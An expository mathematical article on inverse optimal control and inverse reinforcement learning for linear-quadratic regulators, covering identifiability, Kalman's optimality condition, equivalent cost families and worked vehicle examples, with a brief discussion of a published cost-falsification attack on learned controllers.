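# Recovering the cost function behind optimal behaviour, and how its ambiguity can be used for manipulation

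## Optimal controllers, cost functions and the inverse problem

Inverse optimal control is the problem of finding a cost function for which the observed behaviour of a machine, person or animal is optimal. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer first chooses a cost function that penalises, for example, distance from a target or fuel use, and then computes the controller that minimises the total cost. Rudolf Kalman raised the inverse problem for linear systems in 1964, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning.

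Two common reasons for recovering a cost function are to reuse it in designing a controller and to predict behaviour. Engineers usually find a good cost function by trial and error. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, instead propose using the cost function of an expert who already does the task well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a cost function that fits the behaviour is enough to imitate an agent in its current environment, but predicting what it will do in a changed environment requires the specific cost function it faces. Many cost functions often fit the same behaviour, so one that is good enough for imitation may give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

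### States, policies and future cost

At each step of a control problem, the system has a state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed. The controller chooses a control u, for instance a force, and the system moves to a new state, possibly with some random disturbance. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and controls. A policy is a rule that maps states to controls. Recht (2018) explains in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* that we optimise over policies instead of fixed sequences of controls because a controller that looks at the state before acting can keep correcting for the disturbances.

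The stage cost is the cost of one time step. The controller minimises the sum of stage costs over either a fixed number of steps (a finite horizon) or infinitely many (an infinite horizon). With an infinite horizon, the cost i steps ahead is commonly multiplied by γ^i, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and γ = 1 means no discounting. With noise and no discounting, the sum grows without limit, so the controller minimises the average cost per step instead.

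The future cost V(x) is the expected total from state x onwards, current step included. For an optimal policy it satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(x) = minimum over u of [ stage cost of (x, u) + γ · expected V(x_next) ]

The optimal control is the u that attains the minimum. The controller weighs the cost of the present step against the cost of all later steps. An observer sees only the resulting choice, not the two costs separately, which is much of why the inverse problem is difficult.

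### The linear-quadratic regulator

For most systems Bellman's equation has no closed solution. The main exception has linear dynamics and a quadratic stage cost:

x_next = Ax + Bu

stage cost = x'Qx + q'x + u'Ru

The prime denotes the transpose. The matrix Q prices deviations of the state and is positive semidefinite, so that x'Qx is never negative. R prices control effort and is positive definite, so that every nonzero control costs something. The vector q moves the preferred state away from zero. The controller that minimises this cost is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). With Gaussian noise added to the dynamics the problem goes by the name LQG. (That name often also covers controllers that must estimate the state from noisy measurements; here the controller sees the state exactly.)

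To solve the problem, suppose that the optimal future cost is itself quadratic, V(x) = x'Px + h'x + l. The bracket in Bellman's equation is then quadratic in u, and setting its derivative to zero gives a policy of the form u = Kx + k, with a gain K and an offset k. Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, state the discounted solution in full. In the symbols used here it is

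K = −γ(R + γB'PB)⁻¹B'PA

k = −(γ/2)(R + γB'PB)⁻¹B'h

where P solves the Riccati equation

P = Q + γA'PA − γ²A'PB(R + γB'PB)⁻¹B'PA

and h solves h = q + γ(A + BK)'h. The right-hand side of the Riccati equation has a simple meaning. Q is the cost of the present step, γA'PA is the future cost if the controller does nothing now, and the last term is the net saving from acting.

P and the gain depend on Q and R but not on q, which enters only through the offset. The noise and any constant added to the stage cost affect only l, so the LQG policy is the same as the LQR policy. For P and the gain, discounting is equivalent to replacing A and B by √γA and √γB in the undiscounted problem, so results about the gain carry over easily from one setting to the other. The offset does not follow this rule when q is nonzero.

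The Riccati equation can have more than one solution, but the relevant one is the stabilising solution, whose gain brings the undisturbed state back to rest (with discounting, this is guaranteed only for the rescaled system). Two standard conditions ensure that exactly one stabilising solution exists: the controls can drive the state anywhere (controllability), and every motion of the system eventually contributes to the state cost (observability). Huang and Zhu prove that, under these conditions, each choice of Q, R and q gives exactly one optimal policy. The ambiguity arises only in the inverse problem of recovering the cost function from the policy.

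### A scalar example

Take one state and one control, with x_next = x + u, stage cost x² + u² and no discounting. All the matrices equal 1, and the Riccati equation becomes

P = 1 + P − P²/(1 + P)

which simplifies to P² = P + 1. The positive solution is P = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio. The gain is K = −P/(1 + P) ≈ −0.618. Each step therefore shrinks the state to 0.382 of its previous value, and from a start at x = 1 the stage costs add up to 1.618, as they should.

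The same numbers appear when one works backwards from a finite horizon. *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (Byström, Lystad and Nyman, 2010) does this for six steps. At the last step P is 1 and the gain is 0, because control would add to the cost with no time left to reduce later costs. One step earlier they are 3/2 and −1/2, and the step before that they are 8/5 and −3/5. At the start of the problem they are 144/89 and −55/89, which agree with the infinite-horizon values to about four digits. All of these are ratios of Fibonacci numbers.

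If the preferred state in this example is 10 instead of 0, the cost includes a linear term. Up to an additive constant, the stage cost is x² − 20x + u², so q = −20. The gain does not change, and the infinite-horizon policy becomes u = −0.618x + 6.18, which is the old policy applied to x − 10.

Now double both weights, so that the stage cost is 2x² + 2u². P doubles to 3.236, but in the gain formula the factor of 2 cancels and K is still −0.618. For general weights Q and R, the formula of Byström and colleagues for this system gives

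K = −2 / (1 + √(1 + 4R/Q))

which contains the weights only through R/Q. Solving for the ratio gives R/Q = (1 + K)/K² for any gain between −1 and 0. An observer who measures a gain of −0.5 can conclude that control is twice as expensive as deviation. Whether the weights are 1 and 2 or 50 and 100 leaves no trace in the behaviour.

### Discrete decision problems

Much of the literature on the inverse problem concerns systems with finitely many states and actions. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor below 1. It is called Markov because the next state is assumed to depend on the past only through the current state and action. A policy may be random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The agent maximises the expected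 discounted sum of rewards.

Reward is the negative of cost, so maximising reward is the same as minimising cost. Powell, in *Notational conflicts in the RL literature*, traces the letters s for state and a for action back to Bellman. The classical notation of optimal control uses x for state and u for control.

| Linear-quadratic control | Markov decision process |
|---|---|
| state x | state s |
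| control u | action a |
| dynamics Ax + Bu, plus noise | transition probabilities |
| stage cost, to minimise | reward r(s,a) = minus the cost, to maximise |
| future cost x'Px + h'x + l | value of a state (minus the future cost) |
| policy u = Kx + k | policy π(a\|s) |
| inverse optimal control | inverse reinforcement learning |
| cost falsification | reward poisoning |

In the scalar example, every change in the ratio of the weights changes the gain a little. A Markov decision process, by contrast, always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state, and Cao and colleagues note that this choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. If there is one state and two actions worth 1 and 0.9, the agent always takes the better one, and it would do the same if the second were worth 0.1. An observer can therefore infer only which action has the larger reward, not the size of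 the difference.

### The inverse problem

For a given system, discount factor and class of allowed costs, two costs are equivalent if they make the same policy optimal. A cost is identifiable if no other cost in the class would produce the same observed behaviour. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) defines identifiability in terms of sets. The true parameter is identifiable when the set of allowed parameters that reproduce the observations contains only that parameter.

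Both definitions are relative. Equivalence holds for a particular system, and two costs that agree there may recommend different policies once the dynamics change. Identifiability depends on what the observer sees and, just as much, on which costs the observer is willing to consider. In the scalar example neither weight is identifiable if both are free. If the observer knows that R = 1, then Q is identifiable. If the class also admits products of x and u, even the ratio is lost: the stage cost x² + xu + 1.5u² has the same optimal gain of −0.618 as x² + u². (The difference between the two, xu + u²/2, is half the change in x² from one step to the next. It is an instance of a potential term, an addition that sums to a constant along every trajectory.)

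Researchers therefore begin by restricting the class of cost functions. Jin and colleagues remove the common scaling by requiring the diagonal entries of R to sum to 1. Zhang and Ringh set R equal to the identity matrix, which also fixes the relative weights of the different controls. They show that even with this restriction, different matrices Q can give the same gain when there are several state variables.

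The class of costs has to be restricted in some way, because the zero cost makes every policy optimal and so "explains" any behaviour. In a Markov decision process, any constant reward does the same. Taken literally, the definition above makes the zero cost equivalent to every other cost, although the others are not all equivalent to one another. In the linear-quadratic class, requiring R to be positive definite excludes the zero cost. Other uninformative explanations are harder to exclude on formal grounds. Cao and colleagues mention rewards that are positive for the observed action and zero for every other action. The linear-quadratic counterpart is the stage cost (u − Kx)'(u − Kx), which makes any chosen gain K optimal by penalising departures from u = Kx. Excluding this cost requires a class without products of x and u.

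### What the observer has to go on

The most generous assumption is that the observer knows the whole policy, either as K and k or as π(a|s) in every state. Cao and colleagues use this assumption to separate the inverse problem from the statistical task of estimating a policy. If every state recurs indefinitely in the record, the action frequencies in each state converge to the policy. The remaining uncertainty is then only about the cost, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it.

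In practice the observer often has only some trajectories, which may be noisy and may not reveal the whole policy. If all the recorded states of a two-dimensional system lie on one line through the origin, they determine what the gain does only along that line. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) treats finite-horizon trajectories. It gives sufficient conditions for a unique answer when the observations are exact, and an estimator that converges to the true answer when they carry zero-mean noise. Finite-horizon data can also be more informative than a steady policy, because the gain changes from step to step. This does not help in the scalar example, where all six gains depend on the same ratio, but Zhang and Ringh describe a sharp contrast between finite-horizon data and a steady policy when there are several state variables.

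When the data also include cost signals, each record contains the state, the control, the numerical cost received and the next state. The stage cost is linear in the entries of Q, q and R, so ordinary regression can recover it, including its scale, from sufficiently varied data. In the scalar example, if the observer knows that the stage cost is Qx² + Ru², two records are enough. A cost of 1 at x = 1, u = 0 gives Q = 1, and a cost of 1 at x = 0, u = 1 gives R = 1. The controls need not be optimal, and no inverse problem remains. This is the usual situation in reinforcement learning, where, as Recht describes it, the learner tries a policy and receives a trajectory together with its rewards.

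The relation between costs and policies also matters for security, because a learner adopts whatever policy its cost data make optimal, whether or not the data are true. The data often come from outside, for example from users' clicks and ratings or over a network link. Huang and Zhu therefore base their attack on the map from costs to policies rather than on the details of any one learning algorithm. An attacker can work out in advance what a false cost will do, because each cost gives one policy. Since many costs give the same policy, the attacker can also look for the one closest to the truth. Suppose the attacker of the scalar system wants a gain of −0.5 instead of −0.618. Doubling the reported weight on control would achieve this, but it moves the weights a distance of 1 from the true pair (1, 1). Weights of 0.6 on the state and 1.2 on the control give the same gain at a distance of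 only about 0.45. In a simulation by Huang and Zhu, falsifying the cost data by about 2 per cent was enough to make a learned controller steer a vehicle into a dangerous position.

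## Which policies are optimal for some cost

Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, split the inverse problem into two questions. The first is existence, or when a gain K is optimal for at least one quadratic cost. The second, which makes sense only if such a cost exists, is how to find all the weights Q and R for which K is optimal.

Unless stated otherwise, the costs considered here are undiscounted and have the form x'Qx + u'Ru, with Q positive semidefinite, R positive definite, and no products of x and u. Many policies that bring a system safely to rest are not optimal for any cost in this class. An observer who sees such a policy can conclude that the agent is not minimising a cost of this kind, or not minimising it well.

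### Kalman's condition for one control

Kalman posed the existence question in his 1964 paper *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* He worked in continuous time, where the system obeys dx/dt = Ax + Bu and the total cost is an integral, and he allowed a single control. His answer concerns how the control loop responds to oscillations. Suppose an engineer cuts the loop where the control enters the system and feeds in a sine wave of unit size and frequency ω. The wave passes through the system and the gain and comes back as K(iωI − A)⁻¹B, a complex number that gives its new size and its delay. The difference between what went in and what came back is the return difference:

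1 − K(iωI − A)⁻¹B

Kalman proved that a stabilising gain is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when the return difference is at least 1 in absolute value at every frequency. In a plot of the returning wave, this means the curve stays outside a circle of radius 1, so engineers also call this condition the circle criterion.

When the loop is closed, a disturbance added to the control is divided by the return difference before it reaches the system. For a policy to be optimal, then, feedback must not amplify such a disturbance at any frequency. Kalman pointed out that this connects optimal control with the older view of feedback as a way to make a system less sensitive to variations in its components.

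Half of the proof is short. Write G for (iωI − A)⁻¹B, the response of the state to the control. For an optimal gain, the Riccati equation rearranges to

R · |1 − KG|² = R + G\*QG

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The state term G\*QG is never negative, so |1 − KG| cannot fall below 1. The converse takes more work: whenever |1 − KG|² − 1 is nonnegative at all frequencies, one can factor it and read off a suitable Q.

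The condition excludes some controllers that bring a system to rest. Suppose a unit mass is pushed by a force equal to −k₁ times its position minus k₂ times its velocity. Any positive k₁ and k₂ bring the mass to rest, but the return difference stays at 1 or above only if k₂² ≥ 2k₁. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, the controller is optimal for a cost with weights of 1 on squared position, 2 on squared velocity and 1 on squared force. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the mass oscillates on its way to rest, and the return difference drops to 0.87 at ω = √2. This controller amplifies disturbances at that frequency by about 15 per cent and is not optimal for any cost in the class.

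### Overshooting in discrete time

In continuous time the simplest system, dx/dt = u, has no such exceptions. The squared return difference is 1 + K²/ω², so every stabilising gain is optimal for some cost. Its discrete counterpart, x_next = x + u, behaves differently. The state after one step is (1 + K)x, so the gain stabilises the system when K lies between −2 and 0. The relation between gain and weights found earlier for this system, solved for the state weight, is

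Q = K²R/(1 + K)

For K between −1 and 0, this ratio of state weight to control weight is positive, so every such gain is optimal for some cost. For K below −1, the denominator is negative, and so is the ratio. At K = −1.5, for example, the state weight would have to be −4.5 times the control weight, and the class contains no such cost.

These excluded gains overshoot. With K = −1.5, a state of 1 moves to −0.5, then to 0.25. A control of −0.5 would have moved the state from 1 to 0.5. Since the cost is symmetric, 0.5 and −0.5 have the same future cost, but the control cost of this step is 0.25R with a control of −0.5 and 2.25R with a control of −1.5. The same comparison works for every gain between −2 and −1.

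The gain K = −1, which takes the state to zero in one step, is also not optimal for any allowed cost, because it would require R = 0 and R must be positive. Zhang and Ringh show more generally that if A is invertible, then A + BK is also invertible under an optimal policy, so no nonzero state can reach zero in one step.

Continuous-time results therefore do not carry over unchanged. For the optimal gain of −0.618 found earlier, the return difference at the highest possible frequency, where the signal changes sign at every step, is 1 + K/2 ≈ 0.69, so applying Kalman's bound of 1 would wrongly rule this gain out. A 1977 letter, *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems*, states a criterion for systems with one control and discusses the differences from continuous time. Sugimoto (1996), in *Discrete-time-ILQ optimal feedback design by polynomial matrices*, designs controllers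 using what he calls a modified circle criterion. The engineer chooses some eigenvalues of A + BK exactly and places the others close enough to zero that the criterion holds. The resulting controller is optimal for some weights, which the engineer did not have to choose in advance.

### What products of state and control change

All of these exclusions depend on the class of costs allowed. If the class includes costs with products of x and u, any gain K is optimal for the cost (u − Kx)² mentioned earlier, even one that makes the state grow without limit. For example, with K = 1 the state of the scalar system doubles at every step, and the total cost is zero.

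One might object that a cost should at least penalise being away from rest. For stabilising gains this extra requirement does not help. The stage cost

9x² + 8xu + 2u²

is positive unless x and u are both zero, and it makes the overshooting gain of −1.5 optimal, with a future cost of 2x². The product 8xu is negative when the control pushes against the state, so strong corrections become cheap. In one-control systems and in larger ones alike, the existence question has content only because the class leaves such products out.

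Products of x and u can also arise naturally. Suppose that u is a speed that the controller holds fixed for one unit of time, and that the agent minimises the integral of αx² + βu² instead of a sum over the sampling instants. During the step the state moves along x + tu, and integration gives a stage cost of αx² + αxu + (α/3 + β)u². Subtracting the potential term α(xu + u²/2) leaves

αx² + (β − α/6)u²

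The effective weight on control can now be slightly negative, so gains down to −3 + √3, or about −1.27, are optimal for some positive α and β. A little overshooting can lower the cost because the state is far from zero for less of each step.

Satoh and Sugimoto (1998), in *Polynomial ILQ Design of Discrete-time Regulator and the Inverse Problem*, study this relation in the opposite direction, checking whether a gain that is optimal in discrete time also minimises some continuous-time cost. In the scalar system, every gain between −1 and 0 does. An observer who sees a gain of −1.2 in that system should not conclude that the agent is irrational, since the agent may care about what happens between samples.

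### Several controls

With more than one control, the return difference is a matrix, and a bound on it is no longer enough to establish that a feedback is optimal for some quadratic cost. *A complete solution to the inverse problem of optimal control* (Fujii and Narazaki, 1982) completed the characterisation by adding a geometric condition, and proposed a procedure for finding all the quadratic costs that a given feedback minimises. *A complete optimally condition in the inverse problem of optimal control* (Fujii and Narazaki, 1984) relates the geometric condition to the reduced sensitivity of optimal systems. According to Huang and Zhu, Fujii and Narazaki's solution takes the control weights R as fixed. Sugimoto and Yamamoto then gave necessary and sufficient conditions in discrete time, with both Q and R free.

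Two copies of the scalar system, one for each coordinate of a point in the plane, show a new way for a policy to fail. Here A and B are identity matrices and the optimal gain is K = −(R + P)⁻¹P. Because R and P are symmetric, R is positive definite and P is positive semidefinite, the eigenvalues of this gain are always real and lie above −1 and at or below 0. Now consider a controller that moves each coordinate halfway to zero but also pushes the point sideways:

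K = [ −0.5  −0.3 ; 0.3  −0.5 ]

The state spirals towards the origin, and each step reduces its distance to 58 per cent of the previous value. No choice of Q and R makes this spiral optimal, because the eigenvalues of K are complex (−0.5 ± 0.3i). The controller never overshoots in the sense of the scalar example, but its sideways push makes the eigenvalues complex.

A gain K that changes over time must meet a stricter condition, because one constant Q has to explain its value at every moment. Li and colleagues give what they describe as the first complete existence condition for a finite horizon in continuous time, with R equal to the identity. At every moment, KB must be symmetric, with no positive eigenvalues and the same rank as K, and a single positive semidefinite Q must satisfy the Riccati equation throughout. For dx/dt = u, this means that K is never positive and that dK/dt + K² equals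 the same nonnegative number, Q, at all times. Most time-varying gains fail this condition, although each of their negative values would be optimal if held forever.

### Huang and Zhu's three conditions

Huang and Zhu extend the result of Sugimoto and Yamamoto to costs with a linear term q'x. They assume that the system is controllable, that A is invertible and that no control is redundant. Invertibility is a mild assumption, since any system sampled from a continuous-time one has it. The conditions use a factorisation into polynomial matrices in a complex variable z, which plays the part of frequency:

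√γ(zI − A)⁻¹BR^(−1/2) = M(z)N(z)⁻¹

N_c(z) = N(z) − KM(z)

W(z) = N_c(z)N(z)⁻¹

Ψ(z) = N_c'(z⁻¹)W(0)N_c(z) − N'(z⁻¹)N(z)

N describes the system without feedback and N_c the system with it, so W is the return difference again. A stabilising gain K is optimal for some cost in the class if and only if, for some positive definite R:

- W(0) is positive definite;
- Ψ(z) is positive semidefinite for all z on the unit circle;
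- no motion that fails to die out without control is missing from Ψ.

Checking these formulas on the scalar system reveals a sign error. With γ = R = 1 we have M = 1, N = z − 1 and N_c = z − 1 − K, so W(0) = 1 + K. This is positive exactly when K > −1, which correctly excludes the overshooting gains. But Huang and Zhu's explicit formula for W(z) has a plus sign before K where their definition of N_c implies a minus. That formula gives W(0) = 1 − K, which is positive for every stabilising gain and so excludes none of them.

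The printed formula for Ψ has a similar problem. At z = −1 it equals (1 + K)(2 + K)² − 4, which is negative for every gain K between −1 and 0, so the test would reject every optimal gain. Replacing W(0) with its inverse fixes this, and the Riccati equation leads to the same correction. Ψ then equals K²/(1 + K), the state weight Q that goes with R = 1, for every z on the unit circle.

For any system with one control, the corrected conditions on W(0) and Ψ are

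W(0) > 0 and |W(z)|² ≥ W(0) on the unit circle

This is Kalman's condition with a smaller bound. For K = −0.618, the squared return difference has a minimum of 0.48, and it only has to stay above 0.38. The spiral controller fails the condition at W(0). With R equal to the identity, W(0) = I + K, which is not symmetric and so not positive definite. No other R fixes this, because I + K has complex eigenvalues.

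The condition about missing motions also seems to contain a misprint. Huang and Zhu require every component of a vector v to be zero, which leaves nothing to test. Presumably only as many components as the rank of Ψ should vanish. On that reading, the condition can rule out a gain that passes both of the other tests. For example, if x_next = 2x + u, the gain K = −1.5 halves the state at each step. It passes the other tests because W(0) is 0.25 and Ψ is zero everywhere. But the only candidate cost, up to scale, is u² with no weight on the state, and setting u = 0 gives a lower cost.

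### Policies an attacker cannot teach

Huang and Zhu point out that if a target gain fails these conditions, an attacker cannot make the learner adopt it by falsifying the cost parameters, so the search for the smallest falsification has no solution. In the scalar system, an attacker who wants K = −1.5 cannot push the gain past −1, and even a gain of −0.99 requires a state weight about 98 times the control weight.

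Huang and Zhu show that once the gain is attainable, the attacker can produce any offset k by choosing a suitable linear term q. In the scalar system, the attacker can therefore make the state settle anywhere, but cannot make the controller overshoot on the way there.

How far this protects a learner depends on which costs it can fit. The batch learner in Huang and Zhu's study fits a cost from the class to its data and then computes the optimal policy for that cost, so even arbitrary false cost signals can only lead it to a policy that is optimal for some cost in the class. If it could also fit a term in xu, cost signals computed from 9x² + 8xu + 2u² would be enough to teach it the gain of −1.5.

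## Why many quadratic costs give the same feedback policy

An observer who knows the dynamics, the discount factor and an optimal gain K can write down every quadratic cost that makes K optimal. Multiplying a cost by a positive number or adding a potential term never changes the optimal gain. With a single control and an invertible A, these two changes are enough to get from any one of these costs to all the others. With several controls, the gain may also not determine the relative weights of the controls.

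### Scaling and potential terms

As in the scalar example, multiplying Q and R by the same positive number leaves the gain unchanged. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, point out that the same holds when the cost includes a separate weight on the final state.

For the second change, take any symmetric matrix M and add to the stage cost

x'Mx − γ(Ax + Bu)'M(Ax + Bu)

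Since Ax + Bu is the next state, this term charges x'Mx for the present state and refunds the discounted charge for the next one. One step later the charge for that state falls due and cancels the refund. Over N steps everything cancels except the two ends:

Σ γ^i [ x_i'Mx_i − γ x_{i+1}'Mx_{i+1} ] = x_0'Mx_0 − γ^N x_N'Mx_N, with i running from 0 to N − 1

Under any policy that brings the rescaled system to rest, the last term goes to zero as N grows. What remains depends only on the starting state, which the controller cannot change, so the ranking of these policies stays the same. The future cost rises by x'Mx, and P becomes P + M. Gaussian noise only adds a constant to each step. (The corresponding change in discrete decision problems goes by the name of potential shaping.)

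The matrix P itself gives a useful potential term. Completing the square in Bellman's equation yields

x'Qx + u'Ru = (u − Kx)'W(u − Kx) + x'Px − γ(Ax + Bu)'P(Ax + Bu)

W = R + γB'PB

Every cost in the class is therefore a penalty for departing from the optimal policy, plus a potential term. In the scalar example with gain −0.618, W is 2.618 and the identity is x² + u² = 2.618(u + 0.618x)² + 1.618x² − 1.618(x + u)². If the class allowed products of x and u, K would remain optimal for any positive definite W and any symmetric P, so an observer who knew K could not narrow down either matrix further.

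### All equivalent state costs

Without products of x and u, far fewer potential terms are admissible. Multiplied out, the added term is

x'(M − γA'MA)x − 2γx'A'MBu − γu'B'MBu

The middle part has to vanish, so A'MB = 0. If A is invertible, this means MB = 0. The last part then vanishes too, R stays as it was, and the only effect is to replace Q by

Q + M − γA'MA

When MB = 0, the potential depends only on the parts of the next state that the present control cannot affect. The next state's potential is therefore a function of the current state x alone, and the whole added term has the form of an ordinary state cost.

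No other state costs are equivalent for the same R. To see this, multiply the gain formula by R + γB'PB and rearrange it, which gives

γB'P(A + BK) = −RK

Suppose a second matrix Q₂, with future cost P₂, gives the same gain. The right-hand side is the same for both, so B'(P₂ − P)(A + BK) = 0. Since A + BK is invertible when A is, the difference M = P₂ − P satisfies B'M = 0. The Riccati equation is equivalent to Q = P − γA'P(A + BK), and subtracting the two versions gives Q₂ − Q = M − γA'MA, so the second cost differs from the first by a potential term.

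To count these costs, let the system have n states and m controls, none of them redundant. The condition MB = 0 confines M to n − m directions, and a symmetric matrix of that size has

(n − m)(n − m + 1)/2

independent entries. Different choices of M also give different state costs. If M − γA'MA were zero, MB = 0 would imply MAB = 0, then MA²B = 0, and so on. Controllability means that the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on span the whole state space, so M would have to be zero.

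The family includes only costs for which Q + M − γA'MA is positive semidefinite. If Q is positive definite, every sufficiently small M meets this condition.

Zhang and Ringh proved the undiscounted version of this result for R equal to the identity. They showed that Q is not identifiable if and only if some nonzero M with B'M = 0 makes both P + M and the new state cost positive semidefinite. When there are as many controls as states, B is invertible, so M must be zero and the gain determines Q. When there are fewer controls than states, no positive definite Q is identifiable.

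Their requirement on P + M turns out to be redundant. Under the policy u = Kx, the new future cost is a sum of stage costs, and these cannot be negative once the new state cost is positive semidefinite. This slightly enlarges the answer in their worked example, which has

A = [ 1  0 ; 1  1 ],  B = [ 1 ; 0 ],  stage cost x₂² + u²

Zhang and Ringh show that αx₁² + 2αx₁x₂ + x₂² + u² has the same optimal gain for sufficiently small positive α. The gain is also the same for every α from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the state cost is x₂², and at α = 1 it is (x₁ + x₂)², the square of the next value of x₂. Over a whole trajectory, the two total costs therefore differ only by the initial x₂², which the control cannot affect. For α between 0 and 1, the cost is a weighted average of these two, so it has the same optimal gain.

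If Q is only semidefinite, the family can contain just one cost. In the same system, consider the stage cost (x₁ + 2x₂)² + u². Moving along the family by any nonzero amount α gives a state-cost matrix with determinant −α², so the matrix is not positive semidefinite. With R fixed at 1, this cost is therefore identifiable even though there are two states and one control. Such cases are exceptional, because almost any small change to Q removes the uniqueness.

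### One axis of a vehicle

The vehicle examples below are original calculations and do not come from a published study. A vehicle moves along a line with position p and velocity v. In each time step of 0.1 it advances by 0.1v, loses 5 per cent of its speed to drag, and gains 0.1u from the push u:

A = [ 1  0.1 ; 0  0.95 ],  B = [ 0 ; 0.1 ],  γ = 0.9

With Q = I and R = 0.5, the solution of the Riccati equation and the gain are

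P ≈ [ 8.436  3.269 ; 3.269  5.934 ]

K ≈ ( −0.5316  −0.9700 )

Because the first entry of B is zero, MB = 0 leaves only the top-left entry of M free. Call it μ. The formula of the previous section gives

Q(μ) = [ 1 + 0.1μ  −0.09μ ; −0.09μ  1 − 0.009μ ]

and for μ = 5

Q(5) = [ 1.5  −0.45 ; −0.45  0.955 ]

The gain formula uses only the second row of P, and μ changes only the top-left entry, so an agent with the stage cost 1.5p² − 0.9pv + 0.955v² + 0.5u² follows the same feedback policy as an agent with the stage cost p² + v² + 0.5u². From a start at rest at p = 1, the first agent's expected total cost is 13.44 and the second's is 8.44. The difference is 5p² at the starting position, which the agent's actions cannot change.

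The determinant of Q(μ) is 1 + 0.091μ − 0.009μ². It stays nonnegative for μ from about −6.6 to 16.7, and the equivalent costs with R = 0.5 are exactly those in this interval. Some of them have very different weights:

| μ | weight on p² | weight on pv | weight on v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 (lower end) | 0.34 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −0.9 | 0.955 |
| 16.7 (upper end) | 2.67 | −3.01 | 0.85 |

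At the lower end, the state cost is zero whenever v = −0.56p, so it favours a vehicle that is returning to the target. At the upper end, it is zero whenever v = 1.77p, when the vehicle is moving away. Someone who inferred the agents' motives from the weights would describe the two agents in nearly opposite terms, yet both push the vehicle the same way in every state.

Watching the vehicle with a different motor or more drag would not distinguish these costs either. The additions to Q depend on γ and on the first row of A, which describes how velocity changes position. Neither drag nor motor strength affects that row.

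The linear term q'x is also ambiguous. Adding v'x − γv'(Ax + Bu) to the cost, for any vector v with B'v = 0, changes q by v − γA'v without changing the gain or the offset. This adds n − m dimensions to the family. For the vehicle, q can change by any multiple of (0.1, −0.09).

Suppose the agent wants to be at p = 10. Up to a constant, its stage cost is p² − 20p + v² + 0.5u², so q = (−20, 0), and its policy is u = −0.532p − 0.970v + 5.32. Adding 200 times (0.1, −0.09) to q gives (0, −18), and the stage cost becomes p² + v² − 18v + 0.5u². Up to a constant, this is p² + (v − 9)² + 0.5u², the cost of an agent that wants to be at position 0 while moving at speed 9. This agent follows the same policy and also comes to rest at p = 10. With discounting, an early gain in position is worth more than its later loss, so a reward for speed works like a reward for distance.

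### Several controls and the weights in R

If the vehicle has three identical, uncoupled axes, then n = 6 and m = 3. If the observer knows that R = 0.5I, the matrix M can contain any symmetric 3 × 3 block on the three positions, and the family has 6 dimensions. Some costs in the family include products of positions on different axes, even though the policy treats each axis separately.

If the observer does not know R, the gain does not reveal it. Let p, v and u now stand for vectors with three entries each, and take any positive definite 3 × 3 matrix S. The stage cost

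p'Sp + v'Sv + 0.5u'Su

always has the same optimal gain, because a change of coordinates turns it into three copies of the original one-axis problem. Pushing along the first axis may cost a hundred times as much as pushing along the second, provided that errors along the first axis also cost a hundred times as much. The choice of S adds 6 dimensions, so the family has 12 in all, one of which is the overall scale.

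Counting equations shows how much of this is special to identical axes. For a given K, the equation γB'P(A + BK) = −RK is linear in P and R. These two matrices have n(n + 1)/2 + m(m + 1)/2 independent entries, and K supplies at most nm equations. When Q is positive definite, the set of equivalent pairs (Q, R) therefore has at least

m + (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2

dimensions. For one axis this gives 2, namely μ and the scale. For three axes it gives 9, so the symmetry of the vehicle accounts for the other 3.

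The extra freedom comes from a condition on R. Because B'PB is symmetric, RK(A + BK)⁻¹B must be symmetric too. Cao, Li and colleagues use the continuous-time counterpart, in which RKB is symmetric at all times, to limit the possible control weights. For three identical axes, K(A + BK)⁻¹B is a multiple of the identity, so every symmetric R satisfies the condition. If each axis had a different drag, R would generally have to be diagonal, with three free weights.

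Zhang and Ringh's conclusion that Q is identifiable when m = n relies on knowing all of R, including the relative weights of the controls. If R is also unknown, a system with two states and two controls has 6 unknown entries in Q and R but only 4 numbers in K, so at least one dimension of ambiguity remains after fixing the scale.

### Uniqueness in Jean and Maslovskaya's setting

Some published results appear to show less ambiguity than this. *Inverse optimal control problem* (Jean and Maslovskaya, 2018) examined whether the cost is unique in finite-horizon linear-quadratic problems. *Inverse optimal control problem in the non autonomous linear-quadratic case* (Jean and Maslovskaya, 2024) extended the analysis to systems that change over time, and proved that the inverse problem always has exactly one solution with a single control and almost always does with several.

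The difference lies partly in what they count as a solution. They work in continuous time, allow products of x and u, and first reduce every cost to the canonical form

(u − Kx)'R(u − Kx)

with the determinant of R set to 1. This removes the potential term, as in the completed square above. (In continuous time the weight on departures is R itself. In discrete time it is R + γB'PB, because the control also moves the next state.) All the costs Q(μ) of the one-axis vehicle have the same completed square, 0.553(u + 0.532p + 0.970v)². A unique canonical cost is thus compatible with a whole interval of state costs, and someone who wants to know Q has gained nothing from the uniqueness.

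Their result for R is new, however, because their observer has more data and sees the best trajectory between every pair of start and end states, for every duration. Each trajectory is the sum of a part that decays from the start and a part that grows towards the end, and each part has its own gain. The steady policy of an infinite-horizon controller shows only the first gain. The two gains together usually determine R up to scale, but they do not determine Q, because potential terms still sum to a constant when both end points are fixed.

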